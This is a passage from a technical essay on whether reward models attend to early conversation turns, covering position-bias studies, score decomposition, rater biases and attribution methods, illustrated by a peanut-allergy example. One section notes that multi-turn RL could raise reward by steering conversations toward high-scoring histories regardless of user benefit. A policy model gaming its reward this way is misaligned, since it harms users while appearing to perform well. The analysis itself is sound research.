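Later results are more mixed. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the relevant fact at six depths. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end of the input. Some still favoured the beginning, but in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. An early remark in a very long conversation may therefore lack the advantage that the first passage had in the 2023 experiment.

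*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared reasoning accuracy at different positions within two types of filler text. With question-only filler, all five initial models did worse in the middle of inputs of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, by 22 to 94 percentage points. The study then tested four newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. With filler that included solutions, their accuracy in the middle was within 16 points of that at the end for inputs of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but with question-only filler, all four still did worse in the middle.

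Newer models have reduced the effect of position in some settings but haven't removed it. The type of filler also matters, because filler on a similar topic can compete with the relevant text for attention. A mention of a peanut allergy may be easy to pick out of a chat about boots and trains, but harder to pick out of a long discussion of several people's diets.

### Distance between relevant pieces

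Lost-in-the-middle tests usually move a single relevant passage, but a reward model often has to connect two pieces of text, such as an allergy in turn 1 and an ingredient in turn 8. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongPiBench, a benchmark that separately tests the position of relevant pieces and the distance between them.

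In one of its tasks, the model has to list all ten rows of a large table that match a given country. To test position, Tian and colleagues kept the ten rows together and moved them through the input in 16 steps. To test distance, they spread the rows out in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced across the whole input, and varied where the first row appeared. They used inputs of about 32,000 tokens, so the first gap between rows was around 240 tokens and the widest was around 3,600. The percentage of correct rows that the models found was:

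| Model | Together, at the start | Together, worst position | Together, at the end | Adjacent | Smallest gap | Widest gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.0 | 88.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 99.5 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
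| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.5 | 45.0 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

The larger models did well when the rows moved as a block, but most missed many rows when there were gaps between them. Increasing Qwen's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters largely fixed its problem with position, but most of its problem with distance remained.

This makes distance a plausible weak point for a reward model that scores long conversations. But unlike the peanut case, the table task only requires the model to list rows, not combine them. Once it has found the first of ten adjacent rows, it can copy the next nine. Spreading the rows out removes that shortcut, so the sharp drop at the first gap may be weak evidence of how well the model connects distant facts.

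LongPiBench's programming task is closer to scoring a long conversation, because the model must find several entries in a manual and use them together. Results on this task were less regular, and scores rose and fell as the distance between entries grew. From adjacent entries to the widest spacing, Gemini-1.5-Flash fell from 83.9% to 72.6% and Claude Haiku from 67.5% to 53.0%, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 55% at both. These models date from 2024, and none was acting as a reward model.

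### Llama 2 and long dialogues

*Position Debiasing Fine-Tuning for Causal Perception in Long-Term Dialogue* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence from dialogue. It maps the average attention that Llama-2-7B-chat gave to each turn of an example conversation. The last turn received far more than any other. The model neglected a relevant remark in turn 5 and wrote a generic reply that didn't fit the context.

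A single attention map is weak evidence, so the second test matters more. It measured how much harder it became for the model to predict the correct reply when one utterance was replaced with filler such as "hello" or "thank you". Ideally, replacing a relevant utterance should have a large effect and replacing an irrelevant one should have a small effect. Llama 2 showed this difference only in the last one or two turns. Changes to the last few turns also affected its predictions more, whether or not those turns were relevant. Qwen-14B-chat behaved similarly.

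Removing all position information stopped the model from focusing on particular turns, but also damaged its understanding so badly that it could no longer identify relevant utterances. Fan and colleagues got better results by keeping position information within each utterance, removing it between utterances and fine-tuning the model.

They also found that, in two dialogue datasets, the distance between a reply and the utterances relevant to it was very unevenly distributed, and they suggest that this imbalance may cause the bias. If relevant remarks usually come late, favouring late turns is sensible on average but goes wrong when the reply depends on an early remark.

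Newer dialogue tests find similar errors. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that models lose track of inconspicuous constraints over several turns and sometimes link a reference to a plausible recent item when the correct one is further back. In *SEQUOR* (2026), where a single constraint from turn 1 applies to the whole conversation, average adherence fell by 26% between turn 1 and turn 50.

Accuracy can decline over many turns for reasons other than position. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72% in turn 1 to 6% in turn 10 with one of the tested methods, but the number of constraints also grew. If a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies all ten about 60% of the time, wherever they appear. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that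 spreading one task over several turns lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on average across eight models. This shows the multi-turn format is hard but doesn't isolate the effect of position.

Position made no difference in one experiment. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked LLM judges to give yes-or-no verdicts on many items in a single conversation. A history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" answers shifted later verdicts by about five percentage points on average. In a follow-up on two small models, five one-sided turns caused the same shift whether they came at the start or end of a 50-turn history or were spread throughout it. The general tone of a history may therefore affect a judge regardless of position, even if a specific fact is easier to use in some places than in others.

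### What preference training might change

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared MPT-30B with its instruction-tuned version and found a U-shaped curve of accuracy by position in both. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and answers, reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 percentage points to around 4.

"Lost in the Middle" compared Llama 2 base models with chat versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The 7B models mainly favoured recent passages with or without this extra training. The training reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from 20 points to 10 for the 13B models, but changed little for the 70B models.

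Position effects can survive chat training, though they get weaker in some models. We can't tell how much of the change came from preference training, because Llama 2's chat models differ from the base models in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. These results also come from chat models, and training a reward model could change its use of early turns differently.

We can therefore only infer how position affects attention in a reward model. If its training hardly changes attention, it should keep most of the language model's position effects. Pairs in which an early remark determines the better reply would train it to use early turns more. If the latest message and the reply are enough to decide nearly every pair, training would do little to increase its use of early turns and could even strengthen a preference for late ones. Wu and colleagues trained networks on lists with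 the answer always at one end or the other, and their results show that a model can learn a position preference from where the useful evidence appears in its training data.

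## What preference pairs teach about the history

The two replies in a preference pair share the same history, so the pair gives a reward model a clear signal about which reply people prefer but a much weaker signal about what the earlier turns contribute.

### Three parts of a score

We can split any score into three parts:

$$r(h,y) = a(h) + b(y) + c(h,y)$$

Here *a* depends only on the history, *b* only on the reply, and *c* on how the two fit together. The split isn't unique yet, because we could add 5 to *a* and subtract 5 from *b* without changing the score. To make it unique, we suppose that every reply is paired with every history, with a fixed weight for each reply and each history. We then require *b* to average zero over the replies, and *c* to average zero both over the replies to each history and over the histories for each reply. This makes *a*(*h*) the average score under history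 *h*, *b*(*y*) the average score of reply *y* minus the overall average, and *c* the remainder.

Take the hiking conversation with and without the remark about the peanut allergy, give both versions equal weight, and suppose a reward model produces these scores:

| History | Score of A (sunflower) | Score of B (peanut) | *a* | *c* for A | *c* for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the allergy | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
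| Without the allergy | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The average scores of the replies give *b*(*A*) = 1 and *b*(*B*) = −1. The reward gap is

$$r(h,A) - r(h,B) = \big[b(A) - b(B)\big] + \big[c(h,A) - c(h,B)\big]$$

which is 2 + 2 = 4 with the allergy and 2 − 2 = 0 without it. The history's own term, *a*, cancels in both cases.

Reply A has the higher *b*, even though the replies are equally good for someone without an allergy, because half of the histories in the average mention the allergy. If only one in a hundred did, the difference in *b* would be 0.04 instead of 2. So *b* depends on the choice of histories as well as on the reply.

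Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, similarly split reward into a prompt-free part, which depends on the reply alone, and a prompt-related part. They argue that simply averaging a reply's score over prompts doesn't capture the model's preference for the reply itself. Their prompt-free gap between two replies is the number that, when subtracted from the reward gap under each prompt, makes the average preference 50%. If the reward gap is 4 under one history and 0 under two others, all equally likely, the ordinary average is 1.33 but the prompt-free gap is about 0.98, because the logistic function limits the influence of the one large gap.

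A training set doesn't contain every combination of history and reply. Mao and colleagues point out that different pairs usually contain different replies, so a model can widen the gaps between chosen and rejected scores, and lower the loss, while ignoring the prompts. In the notation above, each pair constrains only the sum of the *b* and *c* differences, and only for one history. Separating them would require the same two replies under another history, such as a counterfactual edit that removes the allergy.

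### Comparing different conversations

When a reward model compares whole conversations, *a* no longer cancels. In the trail-mix example, both conversations end with the safe reply A, but in one of them the assistant recommends peanuts in turn 4. If *h*₁ is the history with the peanuts and *h*₂ the harmless one, the difference in score is

$$r(h_2,A) - r(h_1,A) = \big[a(h_2) - a(h_1)\big] + \big[c(h_2,A) - c(h_1,A)\big]$$

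Pairs with a shared history don't constrain the first bracket. Adding 10 to every score under *h*₁ would not change the training loss or any predicted preference between replies to the same history, but it could make the conversation with the dangerous suggestion score far higher than the other one.

*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model determines the scores of a fixed set of items, up to one constant, if the comparison graph is strongly connected. In such a graph, a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Pairs with a shared history connect only the replies to that history, so each history has its own free constant. The paper gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

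A neural network, however, scores every conversation with the same weights instead of storing a separate score for each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that existing theory about regression with deep networks doesn't apply directly either, because a single network has to score every prompt and reply. Since the weights are shared, *a*(*h*) takes some value as a by-product of the original language model and of learning *b* and *c*. That value may be sensible, since a network that has learned to penalise peanuts in the last reply may also react to peanuts in turn 4. But if it doesn't react to them there, the loss on shared-history pairs won't correct it.

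This doesn't matter when developers pick the best of several replies to one history, or run reinforcement learning on single replies to histories from a fixed set, because the language model can't change *a*(*h*) in either case. In multi-turn reinforcement learning, though, the model's early replies become part of later histories. If developers add up the scores of all the replies, training can raise the total by steering conversations towards histories with a high *a*(*h*), whether or not users benefit.

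Comparisons between different conversations could supply the missing constraint. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) collected about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, that participants had rated for satisfaction, and formed 5,423 pairs with different ratings. An LLM judge that read the full transcripts picked the better-rated conversation 70.0% of the time. A model that used only measures such as response times, repetition and drift from the user's goal was right 68.2% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80.2% of the time.

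### Why features of the reply come first

The gap is the sum of the *b* difference and the *c* difference, so the loss pushes equally hard on both, with strength 1 − σ(gap). That strength is 0.5 when the gap is 0 and about 0.05 when the gap is 3. If features of the replies already produce a gap of 3, the pair trains *c* with only a tenth of the initial strength. Mao and colleagues call this gradient saturation.

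The imbalance is larger when few pairs depend on an early remark. Suppose the better reply is more detailed in every pair, and in one pair out of 100 only the better reply respects an early remark. At the start, the average push on the weight for detail is 0.5, and the push on the weight for the early remark is 0.005. Once detail alone produces a score gap of 3, the push on the early remark's weight falls to about 0.0005.

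If the more detailed reply is instead the one that violates the early remark, the gap is −3 and the push is 0.95. The most useful pairs for teaching a model to use the history are therefore those in which the replies' own features favor the wrong reply.

If the labels are noisy and people choose the more detailed reply 73% of the time, whatever the history, the best-fitting score gap between the two replies is about 1. At that gap, 73% of pairs push the gap up with strength 0.27 and 27% push it down with strength 0.73, so the pushes cancel. The history can then lower the loss only if it helps predict which pairs fall into the 27%.

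With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, reaching the lowest possible loss requires using early remarks wherever they affect people's choices, but the gain may be tiny. If early remarks decide 1% of pairs, and a model that ignores them can only guess on those pairs, learning to use them lowers the average loss by at most 0.007 and raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Developers could easily miss a difference that small on a general test set.

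The term *c* also covers the fit between the reply and the latest user message, which is probably much easier to learn. In many pairs, the preference depends on whether a reply answers the question. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that relevant text in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF) tends to be near the end of the history. A model trained on such pairs could learn to check replies against the latest message without learning to look further back, so its scores would depend on the history but with a recency bias.

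Mao and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns features of the reply during training. They used SHP, a public set of preferences between Reddit comments, to build a dataset in which the better reply was the longer one in 80% of pairs, then trained a reward model on it from a 1-billion-parameter language model. The model's prompt-related gaps grew gradually, but its prompt-free gaps quickly came to favour long replies, even in the 20% of pairs where the short reply was better.

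They then tried updating the model on pairs with large prompt-free gaps only after the others. On the length-biased data, this raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

In a second experiment, they added copies of half the original pairs, each with an extra instruction to make the answer either as short or as long as possible. They chose the instruction that made the originally worse reply the better one. A model could fit both versions only by using the prompt. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free part of the reward still dominated, and it favoured the replies that people had originally rejected. This model's RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the added pairs and 51.6% for one trained on them with the postponement method.

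So adding pairs with reversed preferences doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from the prompt. But guessing would score about 50% on a test made of pairs, so these models were weak. Larger ones might handle the added pairs better. The instructions also came at the end of the prompt, where they should be easier to use than in turn 1 of a long conversation.

### How much history the datasets contain

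HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, according to Dou and colleagues. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. If every conversation had exactly four exchanges, a quarter of the pairs would have no earlier exchange, and the average number of earlier exchanges would be 1.5. A pair like the peanut case, with seven earlier exchanges, would have to come from an unusually long conversation.

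Dou and colleagues also used a summarisation dataset that pairs two summaries of the same Reddit post. These pairs can teach a model to check a reply against a long text, but not to track a remark across turns. In both datasets, as in most of the preference data that Li and colleagues describe, the pairs differ only in the last reply.

*InterMT* has longer conversations, though they mix text with images. An automated process built its 52,600 multi-turn examples from seed questions, and 41.92% of them have five or more turns. People supplied 32,459 preference annotations on both individual turns and whole conversations. The whole-conversation judgments could constrain *a*(*h*) if they compare conversations with different histories.

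Shared-history pairs are still very good at showing some problems. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a bot and choose between two possible replies at each turn, much as Anthropic did. One reply came from a chatbot fine-tuned on dialogue and the other from a version without that training, which gave replies that made less sense in context. In 93% of conversations, workers preferred the fine-tuned bot on most turns after the first. When workers compared two finished conversations, they preferred the fine-tuned bot only 70% of the time.

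Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsensical replies are more obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. These pairs can therefore teach a reward model a lot about whether a reply fits the immediate context. In two other comparisons, between bots that differed in reply length or size, judging whole conversations worked as well or slightly better. The workers' chats had only six turns per speaker, so neither method tested memory over a long conversation.

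### How people rate whole conversations

Whole-conversation ratings would constrain *a*(*h*), but people may also give some turns too much weight. Psychologists call a stronger influence of early information the primacy effect, and of late information the recency effect. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that the recency effect is more prominent when people judge immediately.

Smith and colleagues looked for these effects in another part of their study, where workers marked each of a bot's six replies and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In a regression of the final rating on the marks for each turn, later turns generally had larger coefficients, which they describe as a possible recency bias. But the first turns were mostly greetings, which are weak evidence of a bot's quality, so some of the difference may be due to relevance rather than recency. The study averaged 68 conversations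 for each of four chatbots, all much weaker than current models.

In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had crowdworkers rate 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than success in earlier turns. In comments explaining their ratings, 10.8% mentioned success at the end. This weighting too could be reasonable, since the purpose of the conversation is to find a film and the last suggestion often determines whether that happened.

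An experiment that moves the same event to different positions gives better evidence. Følstad, Law and van As (2024), in *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, randomly assigned 257 people to groups that did three banking or insurance tasks with a chatbot. In most groups, the chatbot failed at one particular task, which came first, second or third. Average trust in the chatbot at the end was:

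| When the chatbot failed | High-criticality tasks | Low-criticality tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| First task | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Second task | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Third task | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Trust was lower the later the failure came, though a failure in the first task still did some harm even when two successes followed. The peak–end rule holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, so we'd expect a failure in the last task to do the most damage. But the rule gives no clear reason for a failure in the second task to be worse than one in the first, so a gradual recency effect fits the averages better.

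Even this result doesn't prove that people gave recent events too much weight. Trust is partly a prediction about the next task, and recent performance may be a better guide to that task than earlier performance. The chatbot also matched requests to prepared answers instead of using a large language model, and a complete failure is more dramatic than most flaws in a reply.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite pattern. They recruited 51 people to ask for information and 25 others to play a search assistant. They predicted each user's overall satisfaction from a weighted average of ratings for individual turns, and the predictions were better when early turns had more weight. A turn's position mattered more than its rating or the length of the answer.

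These conversations were short, averaging 3.15 assistant turns when users were satisfied and 2.62 when they weren't. The first answer probably resolved much of the user's request. Users also rated every turn in order before rating the whole conversation, which may have reminded them of how it began.

Chu and colleagues also compared the users' ratings with those of outside assessors. Before the assessors revised their work, their combined rating on a five-point scale exactly matched the user's for 33% of conversations and 39% of turns. Labels for whole conversations may therefore be noisier than labels for single replies, at least when outside assessors provide them.

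Fixed weights may also fail to capture how turns affect one another. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) points out that misunderstandings and requests for clarification look like faults in isolation but are normal in successful conversations. Gooding and Grefenstette found that the effect of an early error depended on whether the assistant recovered from it. If the assistant recommends peanuts in turn 4 and corrects itself in turn 5, the correction should reduce the penalty for turn 4, but a fixed weight on turn 4 stays the same whatever happens in turn 5.

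Evaluation methods reflect this disagreement. *SKG-Eval* gives turn *i* a weight proportional to *e*<sup>γ(i−1)</sup>, on the grounds that a plain average scores conversations that improve too low and those that get worse too high. With γ = 0.2 and eight turns, the first turn would get 5.6% of the weight and the last 22.7%. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites Gooding and Grefenstette for the view that early turns have a disproportionate effect on perceived quality. Yet its main setting gives the first two turns 10% each and splits the remaining 80% equally among the others. All turns therefore count equally in a ten-turn conversation, but in a five-turn conversation each of the last three gets almost 27%.

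### Learning the raters' bias

Reward models learn from whatever determines people's choices, including carelessness. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who partly rely on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. If these defaults rank replies consistently, the Bradley–Terry model can represent them perfectly, and they become part of the fitted reward. The reward model then scores the worse reply higher whenever the default outweighs the quality difference that raters notice.

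In the peanut case, suppose a careful rater would prefer A, the safe reply, by 4, but raters who skim turn 1 give it only a fifth of that margin, 0.8. If they also prefer the more familiar peanut butter by 1, the gap becomes −0.2, and only 45% of them choose the safe reply. A reward model that fits these choices will score the dangerous reply slightly higher, even if it is fully able to use the allergy remark.

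When raters label whole conversations, they can pass a preference for good endings on to the reward model. Suppose they give the last of eight turns 40% of the weight and divide the rest equally. Conversation X has seven turns of quality 8 and a last turn of quality 4, while conversation Y has seven turns of quality 6 and a last turn of quality 10. If all turns matter equally, X is better by 7.5 to 6.5, but the raters prefer Y by 7.6 to 6.4. A reward model with the same bias would also score Y higher. An unbiased model would score X higher, which would count as an error on a test set labelled by the same raters.

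## How to find out which turns move the score

A turn's influence is the change in the reward gap when we change that turn and keep everything else the same. Write *g*(*h*) = *r*(*h*, *A*) − *r*(*h*, *B*) for the gap under history *h*, and *h*′ for the same history with turn *k* changed. The influence of turn *k* is then

$$I_k = g(h) - g(h')$$

A positive value means the original turn pushed the comparison towards reply A. The value depends on how the experimenter changed the turn, so "the influence of turn 1" means little unless we know whether they deleted, reworded or replaced it.

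Changes in raw scores can mislead. Suppose that in the peanut case, A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.8 with the full history. After we delete turn 1, which mentions the allergy, A scores 1.0 and B scores −0.1. Both scores fall by about 2 points, which looks like a large effect, but the gap between them only falls from 1.2 to 1.1. Most of the drop is in the part of the score that depends only on the history, and that part cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

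Conversation scoring is different. In the trail-mix example, the model has to compare two conversations with different versions of turn 4, so the right measure is the difference between the conversations' raw scores.

Researchers can use attention weights, gradients and probes to inspect a model as it runs, but these don't directly measure how much a turn influences the score. To measure that, they have to delete, swap or edit parts of the conversation, or patch the model's activations, and run the model again.

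### Attention weights and attention-based credit

Attention maps take little extra compute because the model already calculates the attention weights. They show which tokens a position draws information from, but not how much that information changes the score. In a model with only a single attention layer, token *i*, with attention weight α<sub>i</sub>, adds α<sub>i</sub>(**w** · **v**<sub>i</sub>) to the score. Suppose a start marker gets 40% of the attention and its **w** · **v** is 0.01, while the word "allergy" gets 2% and its **w** · **v** is 20. The marker adds 0.004 to the score and "allergy" adds 0.4. If the final token attends to "allergy" equally strongly after both replies, both scores rise by 0.4 and the word doesn't affect which reply scores higher.

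Attention patterns still provide useful evidence. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) cites experiments that identified functions for certain attention heads, and describes attention patterns as a partial view of the model's internal computation.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turned a reward model's attention into training feedback in 2024, with a method called attention-based credit. It takes the final token's attention weights in the last layer, averages them over the attention heads and rescales them so that the weights on the reply's tokens add up to 1. Token *t* of the reply then receives

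$$\hat{r}_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,r + (1-\beta)\,r\,\mathbf{1}[t = \text{last}]$$

where *r* is the reply's score, β sets how much of it to spread out, and the final term goes to the last token only. If β is 1, the reply scores −2 and "peanut" has a 10% share, "peanut" receives −0.2. Attention weights are never negative, so the harmless word "apple" also receives a penalty. The paper lists this as a limitation: good and bad parts of a reply get credit with the same sign.

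The rescaling leaves out the history. If the final token gives 60% of its attention to the history and 4% to "peanut", "peanut" gets a 10% share and turn 1 gets nothing. This makes sense for training, because the language model can only change its own reply, but it means the method can't show which earlier turn moved the score.

Attention-based credit did better than both ordinary RLHF and dividing the reward equally among the tokens when GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews. It reached ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half the steps, while equal division did worse than ordinary RLHF. In single-turn dialogue, the average reward during training was 6.55 with attention-based credit and 5.78 with ordinary RLHF. Equal division gave 6.44, so most of that gain came from having feedback at every token.

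The paper also proves that a language model optimal for the redistributed reward is optimal for the original one. The proof doesn't depend on where the weights come from, so it isn't evidence that attention identifies the tokens responsible for the score.

Later methods mostly use attention from the language model being trained, not from the reward model. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses attention maps from the middle layers to find the tokens that contribute most to the final answer, and gives them more of the reward or penalty. *ATTNSR* (2026) assigns credit to whole steps in tasks where a model acts in an environment. It traces attention backwards from the final step and corrects for recency by lowering the share of credit that recent steps receive. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 91.2% to 97.1%. Weights that simply increased over time gave 92.3%,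 so the attention pattern seems to contain useful information. On a shopping benchmark, success rose by less than a point and the official score fell by about one. *ATTNSR* treats attention as a heuristic for relevance, not as evidence that a step contributed causally.

### Gradients

Gradient attribution estimates how much the gap would change if a token's input vector changed slightly. If we replace the vector **e**<sub>i</sub> with **e**′<sub>i</sub>, the estimate is

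$$g(h') - g(h) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\, g(h) \cdot (\mathbf{e}'_i - \mathbf{e}_i)$$

One backward pass per reply estimates how each token in the conversation affects the score. Unlike attention weights, these estimates have a sign, which shows whether the token raises or lowers the score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives each token in a reasoning step a signed score for its influence on the step's reward, and uses these scores to divide the reward among the tokens.

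*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) checks token weighting by shuffling the weights among the tokens of each reply, which keeps the same set of weights but assigns them to the wrong words. Part of the training gain depended on the correct assignment, so unequal weights alone did not account for all of it. The same check could be useful for attention-based credit.

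Gradients can understate a turn's effect when the model's response to it has levelled off. Suppose the allergy adds 2σ(*x*) to the gap, where *x* is 6 when the history mentions the allergy and −6 when it doesn't. Removing the mention lowers the gap by 1.99. But the slope at *x* = 6 is only 0.005, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.06 over the 12-unit change in *x*. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two versions, which takes more computation.

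To find fragile wording, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) picks the tokens in each reply with the largest gradients, has GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning, and repeats this until the reward model reverses its preference. It computes gradients only for the reply and holds the prompt fixed, so it gives no evidence about early turns, but the same calculation would work for tokens in turn 1.

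### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to see what information those vectors contain. In the peanut case, researchers could train one on the final vectors of many conversations to detect which histories mention an allergy.

A probe can detect information that the score doesn't use. If **w** were (1, 0) in the earlier two-number example, a probe could read the conflict with the user's needs perfectly even though the conflict had no effect on the score. In the last layer of a scalar reward model, you can easily check this by measuring whether the conflict changes the vector in the direction of **w**. There is no such simple check for earlier layers, because later layers may transform or drop the information.

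It is more useful to probe for a conflict between the reply and the user's peanut allergy than for the allergy alone. The final vector may encode the allergy after both replies, in which case detecting it would not distinguish them. The test set should include conversations in which peanut butter is safe, or the probe could succeed by detecting the word "peanut".

In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a probe on the judges' internal vectors picked the better answer in 90.7% of pairs from RewardBench 2, while the judges' own verdicts were right 62.0% of the time. The judges seem to have contained a lot of information that they didn't use in their verdicts, though the probe also had the benefit of training on labelled pairs. On HH-RLHF, whose histories can run to several turns, the probe was right 55.5% of the time and the verdicts 55.1%. This could mean that the judges had little extra information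 about those conversations, or that the human labels were too noisy for a probe to learn from.

Probes are also a poor guide to where a judge makes its decision. Across 41 judges, *Opening LLM Judges* found that changing internal vectors could first flip the verdict a median of 58% of the way through the layers, before the verdict became readable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes to predict whether a judge would change its verdict when two answers swapped places. The probes worked on all four judges tested, but the paper does not conclude that the judges use the signal the probes detected.

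### Deleting, masking and swapping

Deleting a turn and scoring both replies again measures the turn's influence directly, but the edited conversation may be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting only the hiker's first message leaves a chat that opens with an assistant reply, and deleting all of turn 1 may leave the user referring to "the trip" before anyone has mentioned one. Deletion also shortens the conversation and moves later turns closer to its start. Any of these changes can alter the gap between the two scores, even if the allergy has no effect on the scores.

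*LOTAPO* (2026) trains models to answer questions over several rounds of search. It replaces one search turn with a fixed placeholder, keeps all the later turns, and measures how much the likelihood of the correct answer changes. Keeping the later turns is useful when early evidence only becomes important further on. But a later turn may repeat the evidence, and the placeholder is itself unusual text. Applying the method to a reward model would mean measuring the gap instead of the answer's likelihood.

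Masking leaves the text in place but blocks attention to it. To mask turn 1, researchers have to block attention to it from every later position, not just the final token, because the final token may otherwise get information about the allergy mentioned in turn 1 through turns 2 to 8. This kind of masking probably didn't occur in the model's training either.

Accuracy alone can hide the effect of a deletion. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a computer-using agent completed its task. Deleting the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and flipped 22.7% of verdicts. Deleting only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points but flipped 11.6% of verdicts. With yes-or-no verdicts, that means about 6.7% went from right to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Each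 deletion applied to every step, so the results don't show which steps mattered.

Swapping replaces the history with one from another conversation. Each message still reads naturally on its own, but the reply may no longer answer anything the user asked. A full swap can show whether the score depends on the history, but not which turn matters. Swapping a single turn is more specific, though the turns after it may no longer make sense.

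A small effect from a swap is hard to interpret. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows this with simulated people who chose repeatedly among four options with changing payoffs. Xie wrote the rule behind the choices, so he knew how much the choices depended on past payoffs. He then replaced each person's payoff history with someone else's. In the condition where choices depended most on payoffs, this raised the true rule's prediction error by 2.07 nats. It raised the error of neural networks trained on the choices by only 0.08 to 0.46 nats, although they had predicted the original choices well. Past choices contain traces of past payoffs, so a network can predict well without relying much on the payoffs themselves.

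Preference data could have the same problem. A reward model might respond weakly to turn 1 even though the raters relied on it, because later turns hint at the same information. Xie also found that deleting payoffs, replacing them with placeholders and swapping them are not interchangeable tests.

### Why an edit can prove an error

A counterfactual edit changes one part of the history so that a different reply becomes better. In the peanut case, we can change the allergy in turn 1 from peanuts to sunflower seeds. The conversation is still natural and about the same length, but now B, the peanut butter, is safe and A is dangerous.

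Here are invented results for one reward model, always subtracting B's score from A's:

| Turn 1 | Better reply | *r*(*h*, *A*) − *r*(*h*, *B*) | Predicted preference for A | Influence of turn 1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peanut allergy | A | 1.2 | 77% | – |
| Deleted | Neither is clearly better | 1.1 | 75% | 0.1 |
| Sunflower-seed allergy | B | 1.0 | 73% | 0.2 |

The result in the first row is correct, but it doesn't show why the model scores A higher. The model may have used the allergy, or it may score sunflower-seed butter higher regardless of the allergy.

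The second row is suspicious because deleting the only reason to prefer A barely changes the gap, but it doesn't prove an error. Peanuts are a common allergen, so avoiding them may be sensible even when the user hasn't mentioned any allergies. The odd opening may have affected the scores, or a later turn may have mentioned the allergy again.

In the third row, the model gives a higher score to a reply that could harm the user. This is an error whatever the explanation, provided that the edit really makes B better and no later turn contradicts it. Turn 1 moves the gap between the scores in the right direction, but not far enough. Across the two allergies, the model scores A higher by an average of 1.1 (the mean of 1.2 and 1.0), and the allergy moves that gap by only 0.1 in either direction. It would have to move the gap by more than 1.1 for the better reply to score higher both times.

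One error doesn't prove recency bias, because the model might make the same error if the user mentioned the sunflower-seed allergy in turn 8. To test whether position matters, researchers can move the remark to the latest message and score the replies again. If the gap falls to −1.5, the remark does affect the scores, but it has too little effect when it comes early. If the gap stays near 1.0, the preference for A is probably too strong wherever the remark appears.

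### When two turns contain the same remark

Deleting one turn at a time underestimates influence when turns repeat each other. Suppose the hiker mentions the peanut allergy in turn 1 and again in turn 5, and a different reward model produces these invented gaps:

| Mentions kept | Reward gap |
|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Turn 1 only | 1.0 |
| Turn 5 only | 1.1 |
| Both | 1.2 |

Deleting turn 1 lowers the gap by 0.1, as before, and deleting turn 5 lowers it by 0.2, but deleting both lowers it by 1.0. This model uses the allergy well, and either mention of it is enough, so each turn looks unimportant when deleted alone.

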